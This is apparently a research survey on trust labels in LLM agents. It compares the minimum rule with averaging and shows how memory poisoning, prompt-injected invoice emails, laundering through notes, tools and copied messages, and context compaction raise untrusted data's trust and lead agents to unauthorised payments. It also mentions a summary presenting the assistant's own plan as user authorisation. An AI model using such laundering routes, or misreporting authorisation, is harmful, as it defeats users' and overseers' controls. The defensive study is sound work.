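Each step halves the distance to 0.9, so after k steps the value is 0.9 − 0.8/2ᵏ. It passes the payment tool's floor at the second step. The thief's account number can pass through all three documents unchanged, and nobody has checked it. This is label laundering, in which processing alone raises a trust label, and here the labelling rule itself causes it.

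*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that forbids this in an agent's long-term memory. When a model condenses several observations into one memory, each claim that could affect an action gets no more authority than its least authoritative source. Only an event outside the model, such as a confirmation from the user, can raise that authority.

### Levels have no fixed distances

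Averaging requires numbers, but many systems have only ranked levels. The memory design in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* has six: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The ranking determines which of two levels is higher, but not what lies halfway between external and system. *Causality Laundering* (2026) ranks data on five levels, also without distances between them. It gives a tool call the lowest level among all the data the call descends from, a rule that requires only the ranking.

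A designer who wants to average trust levels has to make up the distances between them, and that choice can determine what the system allows. The second column below shows the values of the levels in the memory system that Karunanidhi tested. The third column spaces the same levels evenly.

| Level | Karunanidhi's values | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|
| System | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Privileged | 0.85 | 0.75 |
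| Internal | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Untrusted | 0 | 0 |

Karunanidhi's system doesn't average these values to label outputs. If it did, whether a sink accepted an output could depend on the scale used. A text made from one system-level input and one untrusted input has a mean of 0.5 on both scales. A sink that requires at least internal data would refuse the text with the values in the second column, where internal is 0.7, and accept it with those in the third, where internal is 0.5, even though both scales rank the levels in the same order. The lowest-trust rule labels the text untrusted on either scale.

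If a recoding f keeps the labels in the same order, then min(f(a), f(b)) = f(min(a, b)), so the system gets the same result whether it recodes before or after taking the minimum. The mean has this property only if f stretches or shifts the whole scale evenly. Labels that are sets of possible writers, such as {purchasing} and {legal}, have no mean.

The distances between trust labels would have a meaning if they were based on data, such as the share of past emails that turned out to be fraudulent. But that share covers only emails that have already arrived, and an attacker decides what arrives next. A year of honest messages doesn't make a channel any safer once a thief starts using it.

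### Equal floors and higher floors

With the same floor, the average-trust rule permits every action that the lowest-trust rule permits, because if all of an action's inputs are at or above the floor, so is their mean. It also permits some actions that the lowest-trust rule would block, each of which has at least one input below the floor.

Raising the floor for the mean does not solve this, because the mean can rank a request with a suspicious input above a request without one. Suppose a payment request rests on ten inputs, nine at 1.0 and a suspicious email at 0.1. Their mean is 0.91, so the floor has to be above 0.91 to block the request. That floor also blocks a request whose ten inputs are all at 0.9, the value of the supplier register. The lowest-trust rule with a floor of 0.6 blocks the first request and allows the second.

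The required floor also rises with the number of inputs. With 99 inputs at 1.0 and one at 0.1, the mean is 0.991. A general formula shows how little a high mean guarantees about the worst input. If n inputs have a mean of at least θ, their sum is at least nθ. All the inputs except the worst one add up to at most n − 1, because no value exceeds 1. The worst input must therefore be at least

nθ − (n − 1) = 1 − n(1 − θ).

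If trust values run from 0 to 1 and two inputs have a mean at or above a floor of 0.6, each input must have a trust value of at least 0.2, which is a weak guarantee. For three inputs, this lower bound is −0.2, so one of them could have a trust value of 0. A mean at or above the floor guarantees only that at least one input is at or above it, whereas a minimum at or above the floor guarantees that all of them are.

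A sink with a floor of 1.0, the top of the scale, accepts the same requests under either rule, because a mean equals 1.0 only if every input does. If trusted counts as 1 and untrusted as 0, this covers every two-level system in which a sink requires trusted data, including the basic policy of Costa and colleagues. This equivalence depends on exact arithmetic. One untrusted input among a thousand gives a mean of 0.999, which a program that rounds to two decimal places would turn into 1.00.

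### Multiplying instead of averaging

Some designs multiply trust values. The invoice request would get 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the tool would refuse it. As long as all values lie between 0 and 1, the product is never higher than the lowest value, so adding trusted inputs can't hide an untrusted one. The order and grouping of the inputs don't affect the result. If each value were the probability that a source is right, and the sources made mistakes independently, the product would be the probability that all of them are right.

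Long jobs are a problem for this rule because the product shrinks with each input trusted at less than 1. Ten inputs at 0.9 give about 0.35, and even five give about 0.59, which is below the payment tool's floor. If the system counted each lookup separately, an agent that consulted only the company's own register could no longer pay after the fifth lookup.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies six factors to get the trust value of each record in a memory that several agents share. The factors include the trust in the record's sources and the reliability of the agent that wrote it. Another factor shrinks once for each kind of trouble in the record's history: untrusted or poisoned material, private material, and material whose owner has revoked it. These penalties, in the paper's words, "compound rather than average". The search then ranks records by their trust value multiplied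 by their similarity to the query.

Before the ranking starts, a separate check removes every record that the agent isn't allowed to read. The designers explain that if a missing permission only lowered a record's score, even by a large amount, a record that resembled the query closely enough could still overcome the penalty. In their tests, removing the check helped the agents complete more tasks but allowed unauthorised reads.

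*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, also multiplies trust values. It scores an agent's belief by multiplying the trust in the data's origin, the model's confidence and the consistency of its answers. The system then multiplies this score by its trust in the plan, divides by the risk of the action, and compares the result with a threshold. The survey applies the method to a phone assistant that tried to grab tickets by tapping the screen every 50 milliseconds. Other apps then classified the user as a bot and froze the account. Trust values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and a risk of 0.9 give 0.2, far below the required 1.2. The example is weak evidence for multiplying, because at a risk of 0.9 even perfect trust would give only 1.11, and the system would still block the action.

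### Karunanidhi's test of a trust term in a weighted sum

No published experiment appears to compare the lowest-trust rule and the average-trust rule using the same agents and tasks. The closest evidence is from Karunanidhi's experiments with false statements in an agent's memory, which also measured how well a trust term in a weighted sum could defend against them.

The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each answer is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a model made up a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it, reusing the question's wording so that a search would find them. These 360 false memories were labeled untrusted, and the genuine conversations were labeled internal. For each question, the system retrieved the 15 highest-scoring memories, and another model answered using only those.

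A memory's score is a weighted sum. One term is its similarity to the question, with weight wₛ, and another is its trust value, with weight wₜ. Three further terms cover matters such as age. An internal memory has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0, so the trust term gives the internal memory a lead of 0.7wₜ. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory overtakes it once its advantage in similarity is greater than

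0.7wₜ / wₛ.

The system's default weights were wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which gave a margin of 0.175. The false memories were more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence was, by 0.32. This exceeded the margin, so they ranked above the genuine evidence. Karunanidhi then raised wₜ to 0.35 and lowered wₛ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

| Contents of the memory | Trust weight | Accuracy |
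|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations only | – | 0.850 |
| 360 false memories added | none | 0.300 |
| 360 false memories added | 0.15 | 0.317 |
| 360 false memories added | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| False memories and many harmless untrusted ones | none | 0.317 |
| False memories and many harmless untrusted ones | 0.35 | 0.700 |
| Correct answers labelled untrusted, no false memories | none | 0.858 |
| Correct answers labelled untrusted, no false memories | 0.35 | 0.042 |

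At the original weight, the defence had no measurable effect. The gain from 0.300 to 0.317 could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.80), and a false memory still came first in the results for 87% of the questions. At the higher weight, a false memory came first for only 2% of the questions, and the false memories' share of the retrieved text fell from 20% to 8.8%.

In these first tests every untrusted memory was false, so the trust label alone identified the false memories. Karunanidhi built two mixed stores to remove this advantage. In one, 18.7% of the memories were harmless but untrusted, so only about one untrusted memory in seventeen was false. The higher weight still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so the higher weight also removed irrelevant memories from the results. Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper limit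 for this reason.

In the other mixed store, where the correct answers had come through untrusted channels and there were no false memories, accuracy was 0.858 with the trust term switched off and 0.042 with its weight set to 0.35. The search found none of the evidence at that setting because the trust term lowered every untrusted memory's score by 0.245 relative to an internal one, while similarity could add at most 0.45. Once an internal memory had a similarity of about 0.5, an untrusted one would have needed a similarity above the maximum of 1.0 to outrank it. In a long chat history, some internal memory nearly always reached that level. The answering model mostly handled the loss well, saying in 96.2% of its replies that it didn't have the information.

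Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works for a trust term in a sum like this, because a weight that stops an attacker who can imitate the question also shuts out honest outside information. The experiment tested only two weights, so for the weights between them the claim rests on the formula. For example, with wₛ at 0.45, a trust weight of 0.21 would give a margin of about 0.327, just enough to stop these false memories. Honest outside evidence would then have to beat the internal memories by the same 0.327 in similarity. Karunanidhi's attacker made only one attempt, and an attacker who tried several wordings might gain more than 0.32.

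The system in the experiment, which Karunanidhi's own company develops, used trust as one term in a score that decided which memories to retrieve. It never averaged the labels of several inputs to label an output, so the experiment also tests something different from the average-trust rule. Both methods share a weakness, because a high value in one part of a sum can make up for low trust in another. In the experiment that high value was the memory's similarity to the question, which the attacker controlled directly, while in the invoice example it is the trust of the other documents.

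Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted memories, but hasn't built this. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets a statement's trust to the lower of two numbers, one for its channel and one for its content. Convincing content therefore can't raise a statement's trust above the number for its channel, though doubtful content can lower it. In a simulation with 400 trials for each setting, a flood of false statements from a low-trust source never changed the agent's belief. When that source had the same trust as the others, the attack succeeded every time. The simulation assigned every source its trust level in advance, so it shows how the limit works when the labels are right.

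## What each rule lets through in a pipeline

So far the invoice example has had one model call and one payment tool. A working assistant usually takes several steps and can use many tools, so a single label can affect many actions.

### From the email to the planner

Suppose the assistant handles the invoice in stages. One model call, the summariser, reads the outside email (0.1) and the supplier register (0.9). It writes a note with the supplier's name, the due date and the new account number from the email. The system saves the note in memory along with its label. Later a second model call, the planner, reads the note and the user's instruction to pay the invoice (1.0) and decides what to do.

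| Text | Lowest-trust rule | Average-trust rule |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser's note | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| The planner's output | min(1.0, 0.1) = 0.1 | (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 |

As before, the extra step lifts the average from 0.667 to 0.75.

### Five sinks

Every tool call that the planner makes inherits the label of its output. The assistant can reach five sinks, whose floors are invented like the other numbers in the example:

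| Sink | Trust floor | Lowest-trust rule (0.1) | Average-trust rule (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display to the user | 0 | permits | permits |
| Calendar entry | 0.4 | blocks | permits |
| Email to an outsider | 0.5 | blocks | permits |
| Payment | 0.6 | blocks | permits |
| Running code | 0.9 | blocks | blocks |

Without the outside email, the planner's output would have a trust label of 0.9 under the lowest-trust rule and 0.95 under averaging, and all five sinks would accept it under either rule. Including the email therefore causes four sinks to reject the output under the lowest-trust rule and one to reject it under averaging.

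**Display.** A floor of 0 lets everything onto the screen. The user learns that the supplier seems to have changed banks, and can call the supplier on a number already on file. But the user may believe the note without checking, as in Barracuda's invoice case, so the screen should also show where the account number came from. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* proposes dialogs that highlight the origin of untrusted data. In *SPA*, the screen can have a higher floor, and the system replaces any item that fails the check with a redaction marker and shows the rest.

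**Calendar.** The planner wants to add the invoice's due date to the calendar. The average-trust rule allows this, which is useful, and somebody can easily delete a wrong date. The lowest-trust rule blocks the entry even though most entries like it are harmless. But the entry might also contain the line "pay to the new account", which a colleague could follow a week later without seeing the email.

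**Outside email.** The average-trust rule lets the assistant acknowledge the supplier's message, which saves an employee some time. If the sender is a fraudster, he gets a reply in the company's name, perhaps with the payment date, and can use it to make his next message more convincing. A confidentiality label might keep the date out of the reply, but it wouldn't stop an outsider from influencing what else the company writes.

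**Payment.** Under the average-trust rule, the pipeline sends the money to the account in the note. If the email is honest, the supplier gets paid a little sooner than under the lowest-trust rule, which holds the payment until somebody has checked. If the email is fraudulent, the money is lost. Of the four attacks that succeeded in *SPA*'s single-request tests without label checks, three were unauthorised transfers and one changed a password.

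**Running code.** Code on a company computer can do far more damage than one payment, and both rules refuse to run it. Under averaging, though, the refusal may not last, because each added trusted document raises the value. Two revisions, each with another document at 1.0, would raise it from 0.75 to about 0.938, and the code would run. Under the lowest-trust rule, the value stays at 0.1. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that in their own system, which checks an agent's tool calls and combines trust labels by taking the minimum, no further reads can make a call pass once it has failed a trust floor.

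### Confirming one calendar entry

The lowest-trust rule also blocks actions the user has plainly asked for. Suppose the user writes, "Put the delivery date from the supplier's email in my calendar." The date appears only in the email, so the entry gets 0.1, below the calendar's floor of 0.4. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would allow this entry, but also any other entry that an outsider can get the assistant to make.

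Instead, the system can show the user the finished entry, with its date, title and source, and ask for approval. If the user agrees, the system adds only that entry. The email keeps its label of 0.1, and the payment tool still rejects the planner's request.

In APPA, a person, a fixed rule or a second model can approve a call, within limits that the deployer sets in advance. The approval covers one exact call with all its arguments, so the assistant needs a new approval if it changes the date. The system uses up the approval in the same step and leaves the labels unchanged.

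*PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' memory, attaches the user's endorsement to a value and a tool and keeps it indefinitely. This spares the user repeated questions, but the system doesn't check combinations of values that the user endorsed separately. For example, a user who confirmed an account number for one payment and a large sum for another hasn't agreed to send that sum to that account.

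Asking users for confirmation can make a strict system usable. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a system that compares sensitive values in a tool call with what the user intended. Harmless tasks succeeded 46.7% of the time without user confirmation and 93.3% with it. The main benchmark is synthetic, and the paper leaves a study of human confirmation to future work, so the higher figure doesn't show how carefully people would read the requests.

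### One label for the context or one for each value

In the table of sinks, the planner's whole output has a single label. But a payment request consists of a decision to pay, an amount and an account number, each of which may come from a different source.

Suppose the user writes, "Pay this invoice, 2,300 euros, to the account in the register", and the planner fixes that step before the assistant opens the email. The decision and the sum come from the instruction, and the account comes from the register. The payment's trust score is min(1.0, 0.9) = 0.9, which passes the floor of 0.6. The assistant can open the email before the payment goes out, for instance to report its contents, without adding it to the payment's inputs.

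If the user instead makes the payment depend on a delivery confirmation in the email, the lowest-trust rule labels the payment 0.1 and the tool refuses it, as in the similar plan that *SPA* rejects. The average-trust rule would let the payment through, so an outsider could trigger a payment for goods that never arrived, though they couldn't redirect the money.

A context label would be 0.1 in both cases once the assistant had opened the email. To keep the first payment at 0.9, the system has to commit to a plan without using the email's contents, and store those contents as a separate value with its own label.

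*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system that has both kinds of label and in which an agent acts by writing small programs. Each program has a current label that works like a context label. The program can also run part of the work separately and receive the result as a sealed value. The program's own label doesn't change unless it opens the value, and it can pass the sealed value to a tool that checks the value's label.

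Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA by assuming that every injection works. Whenever a subordinate agent received text with a planted instruction, they replaced its task with that text, which gave the attacker full control of the agent. ELBA resisted all 735 injections for each of four models with the label policy on, and between 425 and 621 with it off. Labels can thus contain an agent that an attacker already controls, but here they also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks completed under attack by 33% to 44%, depending on the model.

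The decision to call a tool needs a label, as well as the values passed to it. *PerMIT* restricts the values that reach sensitive tools, but this restriction doesn't authorise the call itself, and a tool with no checked arguments satisfies it automatically. An attacker could therefore get past the check by persuading the assistant to call a tool named "run this month's payments", which takes no arguments. The program-counter labels in *SPA* are meant to label the decision to make such a call.

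A value with a high label can also be wrong for the task. The register lists an account for every supplier, all labelled 0.9, so the payment tool would accept an account from the wrong row. Ameur and colleagues try to catch this kind of error by comparing values with the user's intent.

### Floors for real tools

Existing systems often have fewer trust levels than the five floors in the example suggest. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues. The feature, which is still experimental according to Microsoft's documentation, keeps the design's two trust levels, so a developer who uses only these labels must treat a calendar entry either like a payment or like text on a screen.

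In APPA, each tool has a contract that states the label its results carry and the requirements for running it. Requirements can include a trust floor, a set of permitted recipients, or an earlier step such as a logged clearance. In one of their test configurations, Kravchenko and colleagues let answers reach the user at an intermediate trust level, but required the top level for writing to memory or delegating work. They also restricted the values of some arguments. For example, a tool that sorted emails accepted only "normal" and "spam" as categories, so the text of an email couldn't cause it to be marked as important.

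APPA compares the floor with the label that the agent would have after the call, because some tools read and act in a single step. One test tool reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to somebody. A check based only on what the agent had read before the call would approve the email, and the system would detect the confidential material only after sending it. The same problem arises with trust. If a tool fetches the latest invoice email and pays the account listed there, the agent's label might be 0.9 before the call and 0.1 after it. Because a tool may return something that its contract didn't declare, APPA checks the actual result again before the agent can read it.

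### Data without a label

Many tools return results without a trust label. Treating all of these results as trusted leaves the agent open to attacks, but a developer who marks them all untrusted will block much of the agent's work.

Kravchenko and colleagues postpone the decision. Their system marks such a result as unknown, a status outside the order of trust levels. It keeps a partial label with the lowest trust among the labelled inputs and a list of the unlabelled sources. The agent can go on working with the data until a sink needs a definite label. The label is then assigned by a cast, a procedure that the deployer registered in advance. Every cast has a ceiling that its answer can't exceed. If there is no suitable cast, or the cast fails, the system refuses the call.

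Suppose the assistant combines the user's instruction and the register with an answer from a new delivery-tracking tool, which has no label. The partial label is 0.9, with the tracking tool's label still unresolved. The display has effectively no minimum label, so it can show the result immediately. The calendar requires at least 0.4, so the system runs the cast, which can return at most 0.5. If the cast returns 0.5, the output's label is min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5, which is high enough for the calendar and the outside email but not for a payment.

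The cast could be mistaken. If the tracking data deserved 0.1, the calendar entry would go through when it shouldn't, but the ceiling would still keep the data away from the payment tool. Leaving the unlabelled answer out of the calculation would be much worse under either rule, because the output would get 0.9 or 0.95 and the assistant could run code based on it.

In 1,320 test runs with the full system, Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attack, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the benchmark, the model and the prompt. On one of the two benchmarks, a set of 20 office workflows, attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of runs without enforcement. One model completed 88% of these workflows with the full system. Without the ability to carry out the remedies that APPA suggests after a refusal, such as obtaining an approval, it completed only 35%,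 and still no attack succeeded. The checks were evidently enough for safety in these tests, but the model needed a way to continue after a refusal to complete most of its work. The researchers designed the workflows to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, so they are a favourable test.

### When a long context becomes a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the software running the model has a model summarise the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

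Compaction turns everything the agent has read into one text. If the context held 19 texts at 0.9 and the outside email at 0.1, averaging would label the summary 0.86, which is high enough for every sink in the table except running code. The lowest-trust rule would label the whole summary 0.1, including the correct account number copied from the register. A payment labelled 0.9 before compaction would then fail if the assistant took the account number from the summary. To avoid this, the system has to keep such values outside the summary, with their own labels.

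Two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, do something riskier than either rule. When they automatically compact their context, they insert the summary as a user message. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded for *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. In the invoice example, words from the outside email would come back with the user's value of 1.0.

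This placement matters most for defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the latest user message and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and limits their arguments, and ordinary code enforces it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases when the policy was fixed at the first request, compared with 41 when it was rewritten. After a compaction, however, the latest user message may be the summary, and the model would then write the policy from that.

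In banking tasks with planted attacks, a summary placed in the user's position led Progent to write a policy naming the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. The same summary supplied as a tool result led to such a policy in none of 28 cases.

Newer models are good at spotting planted commands when they write summaries. Two of them flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They did much worse with plain data. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, gave a different account number and no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. The policy derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, and a stronger policy-writing model still allowed it in 59% of cases. The policy derived from the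 user's own messages never allowed it. When an agent acted on policies derived from summaries, it sent the money to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate sender wrote the notice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the system allows a payment to the account in the notice. For any system that has only the text to go on,

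p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The decision depends only on the text, so the probabilities of allowing the account in the two cases can differ by at most TV. If the attacker's notice is indistinguishable from a genuine one, the distance is 0, and the system allows the forged account as often as the genuine one.

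Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary doesn't reliably prevent transfers to that account either. Of 410 banking policies written from such summaries, 78 still allowed one, mostly because they didn't restrict the recipient.

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy writer different texts. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the messages word for word through compaction. The policy writer receives only these messages, complete and in order, while the agent still reads the summary. If a message is missing, altered or replayed, the policy permits nothing. In 40 sessions with planted attacks, seven attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary, and none did when it came from the tagged messages and the agent still read the summary. The agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of 9, and 19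 when it received the summary as a tool result. The tests replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has yet built this remedy into a product.

Two other approaches also held up fairly well in the same tests. CaMeL, a design that attaches permissions to individual values, let through 3 attacks in 36 banking sessions after compaction. Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks tool calls, has treated summaries as the assistant's words since October 2026. When the researchers edited a summary to include a claim that the user wanted to pay the attacker, the older version approved 5 of 33 such calls, and the newer version approved none.

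Even without an attacker, a summary can include a permission the user never gave. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation. In APPA, such a summary would have no effect on a blocked call, because an approval exists only as a record in the system's log and nothing the model writes can create one.

The gate protects only what the user has said. In the invoice example, the user asks for a payment but doesn't give an account number, so the number has to come from the register or the email. The bound on text-only systems still applies to the choice between them unless the system can authenticate the number's source.

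## How low trust gets lost between steps

The lowest-trust rule takes the minimum over a list of inputs, so its result depends on the list being complete. In the invoice example, which uses invented trust values, leaving the email off the list raises the payment request's trust from 0.1 to 0.9, and the tool pays the account named in the email. The mean rises less, from 0.667 to 0.95. An omission affects the minimum more because the missing input may be the one that set it.

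Laundering, in which processing alone raises a trust label, often begins when a step keeps a claim but discards the record of its source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this provenance loss. For example, a later step can still read an account number but can't determine whether it came from the user or a stranger, and rereading the text doesn't recover the record.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways low trust can get lost when an agent keeps a memory between sessions. The attacker can write outside content that the agent may store, but can't alter the labels directly or approve actions in the user's name.

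### The agent's own notes

On Monday the agent reads the email, which has a trust label of 0.1, and writes a note saying that the supplier has a new account. The memory stores this as the agent's own note, and the system labels all such notes 0.7. The note should have been labeled 0.1, because the email was its only source. The system lost that label when it saved the note, because it recorded who wrote it but not what the agent had read.

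On Tuesday the agent prepares a payment from the user's instruction, the register and the note. The lowest-trust rule gives min(1.0, 0.9, 0.7) = 0.7, which is above the payment tool's floor of 0.6, so the payment goes through. With the note's correct label of 0.1, the result would be 0.1 and the tool would reject the payment. The average-trust rule would allow the payment in both cases, at 0.867 with the wrong label and 0.667 with the correct one.

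Models launder text this way without special prompting. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested several models by having them condense past observations into memories, without telling them to keep track of sources. The small model Qwen2.5-3B presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation in 99.0% of malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo. The agent then took the unauthorised action in only 8.3% of cases, but the misleading memories remained in the memory store.

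In a synthetic test with the same model, filtering the finished memories for signs of outside origin didn't help. Attacks succeeded in 86.7% of cases with or without the filter. When the memories mentioned their sources in their text but nothing checked the tool calls, the rate was 96.7%. The system therefore has to store the label separately from the text and enforce it before the agent acts. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes the same loss of provenance in context compaction.

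### A trusted tool that repeats its input

Suppose the agent passes the email to the company's document converter, whose results normally have a trust value of 0.9. The converter correctly returns the same text in a new format. If the system labels the result according to the tool alone, it drops the email's low label and gives the thief's account number a trust value of 0.9 instead of min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1.

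Under the average-trust rule, the converted text would get (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. A payment based on the instruction, the register and this text would get 0.8, so the tool would pay even though the system had included the email in its calculation.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* distinguishes between the source of an answer and the trustworthiness of its contents. A label such as "trusted tool" can make the two easy to confuse, but good evidence that an answer came from a particular tool doesn't make the answer's contents trustworthy.

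*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports a simulation in which a limit on low-trust sources kept the success rate of attacks using false statements at 0%. When the same statements arrived through a trusted tool and took on the tool's label, the rate rose to 100%. It returned to 0% when the statements kept their original source's label. The simulation supplied that label itself, and the paper leaves the tracking needed to do this in a real system to future work.

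### Copies that look like agreement

An attacker can also send three emails that give the same new account number. Each email has a trust value of 0.1, and the account number should have the same value no matter how many emails repeat it. The low label is lost if the system counts matching statements and treats a high count as confirmation.

Averaging works better against this than against a single email. Two more emails lower the payment's mean from 0.667 to (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.44, and the tool refuses the payment. But the attacker can combine the routes so that one copy stays at 0.1, another becomes an agent's note at 0.7, and a third comes back from the converter at 0.9. The mean is then 0.72, and the tool pays. The minimum is still 0.1 as long as the system lists the original email.

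Majority counting gives only limited protection against false statements. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* simulated a memory that followed the majority, with four trusted statements supporting the true answer. The memory kept that answer against three false statements but not against ten. Louck counts agreement only between trusted sources that are independent of one another, so repeated outside messages never serve as confirmation.

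### Binding the label when data arrives

Louck proposes a system called TMA-NM, in which a monitor made of ordinary code labels each item as it enters memory. The label depends on whether the item came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. The item's wording doesn't affect the label, so an email isn't trusted more because it says the bank has confirmed its contents. Karunanidhi's memory system also sets labels as items enter memory. A component that writes to it may declare a trust level equal to or lower than its own, but not higher.

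Anything the agent derives from stored items inherits the lowest trust among them. Monday's note would therefore get 0.1, whatever its wording.

For tools, the monitor applies the rule at the call boundary, where data enters and leaves the tool, and doesn't track data inside the tool. The result gets the lowest label among the arguments and memory items that the agent passed in. It counts as trusted only if all of those are trusted and the tool is on a list of tools whose own data the company trusts. The list serves the same purpose as the baseline labels in *SPA*, which mark web search results as untrusted whatever the query.

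The boundary rule is deliberately cautious. If a tool checks whether the account number in the email has the right number of digits, its yes-or-no answer also gets a trust label of 0.1, even though the attacker has little control over that answer.

Before a consequential action, the monitor checks where the most important value came from, such as the account number in a payment. If an untrusted item supplied it, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user. As in APPA, the approval covers only one call with that exact value and amount.

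### Three results about a small model

Louck calls a labelling rule malleable if laundering can raise a label. Formally, if D(x) is the label that rule D gives to item x, the rule is malleable when D(τ(x)) > D(x) for at least one item x and one series of laundering steps τ. Otherwise, it is non-malleable. The lowest-trust rule is non-malleable if the system records every input, because a minimum can't be higher than any value in its list.

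Louck specified the memory in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps, and used the program TLC to examine every state the system could reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. Its security condition is that no untrusted item can cause a consequential action without two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user.

The first theorem is that a defence fails if it decides from an item's wording, or from a derivation record that laundering can alter. TLC found a violation in three steps: store an untrusted item, paraphrase it, and act on it. For the second theorem, Louck switched off the step that labels items as they are written, and TLC again found a violation. The third theorem covers the complete design, for which the security condition held in all 3,270 reachable states.

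The first theorem is narrower than the claim in the paper's summary that no defence based on derivation history is sound. In the model, paraphrasing can erase the derivation record, so the theorem doesn't apply if ordinary code keeps that record where paraphrasing can't change it. Louck accepts that a derivation-based system with labels bound to origin in this way would be an instance of TMA-NM.

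An exhaustive search of three slots can't rule out an attack that needs a fourth. Louck therefore adds an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. TLC checked the steps from every state satisfying the condition, including states the system could never reach. This check still used the small model, and Louck extends it to any size by hand:

- Writing fills only empty slots, so it can't change an item that has already caused an action.
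- Paraphrasing changes the wording and the derivation record, neither of which affects the decision to act.
- Raising a label requires two independent trusted sources.
- Acting is possible only when the item meets the security condition.

None of these points depends on the number of slots or sessions, so the extension is plausible, but Louck leaves a full machine-checked proof to future work. The last point also means that the third theorem has little to establish, because the system checks the same condition that the theorem says it never violates. The proof assumes that the harder task, finding each item's true origin, has already been done.

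*PerMIT* includes theorems about a single user's memory, which the proof checker Lean 4 verified for runs of any length. One theorem is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is a value the user either typed or endorsed for that tool. The proof assumes that a user who accepts a displayed value authorises that exact value for the named tool. It does not cover whether the user was right to accept the value.

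### Tests on eight models

Louck's benchmark covers 12 domains, including finance, travel and healthcare, and five kinds of consequential tool, such as payments and sending data. The main study used eight models from six companies. It compared an undefended agent with TMA-NM and with Louck's versions of three other kinds of defence:

- Content scoring judges whether a memory looks harmless.
- Lineage tracking refuses to act on a memory if it has a surviving link to an untrusted source.
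- Session-based information-flow control, modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, tracks labels within a session and assumes that long-term memory is clean.

The table gives the percentage of runs in each category in which the action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, mean of three routes | Legitimate action with trusted support | Legitimate action without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
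| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage tracking | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Session-based control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Laundering attacks also succeeded 68% of the time against the undefended agent, so content scoring and session-based control gave no measurable protection. The undefended agent's rates were 74% for attacks through its own summaries, 68% for tools that repeated their input and 61% for false agreement. Lineage tracking stopped the false agreement but failed on the other two routes, so its mean rate was 47%. TMA-NM allowed none of the 192 attacks on each route, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.0% for its true rate on each. A 0 in the last column means that the action didn't run automatically, and TMA-NM asks the user to confirm it.

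A second study varied how well the attacks were disguised. Across all styles of disguise, attacks succeeded in 31.2% of runs without a defence, 11.2% with lineage tracking and 10.6% when a model judged whether each memory was malicious. With TMA-NM, none of 4,032 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 95.9% of its legitimate tasks, as many as without a defence. When the origin labels were removed, attacks succeeded as often as they did without a defence. When labels could not be raised, still no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

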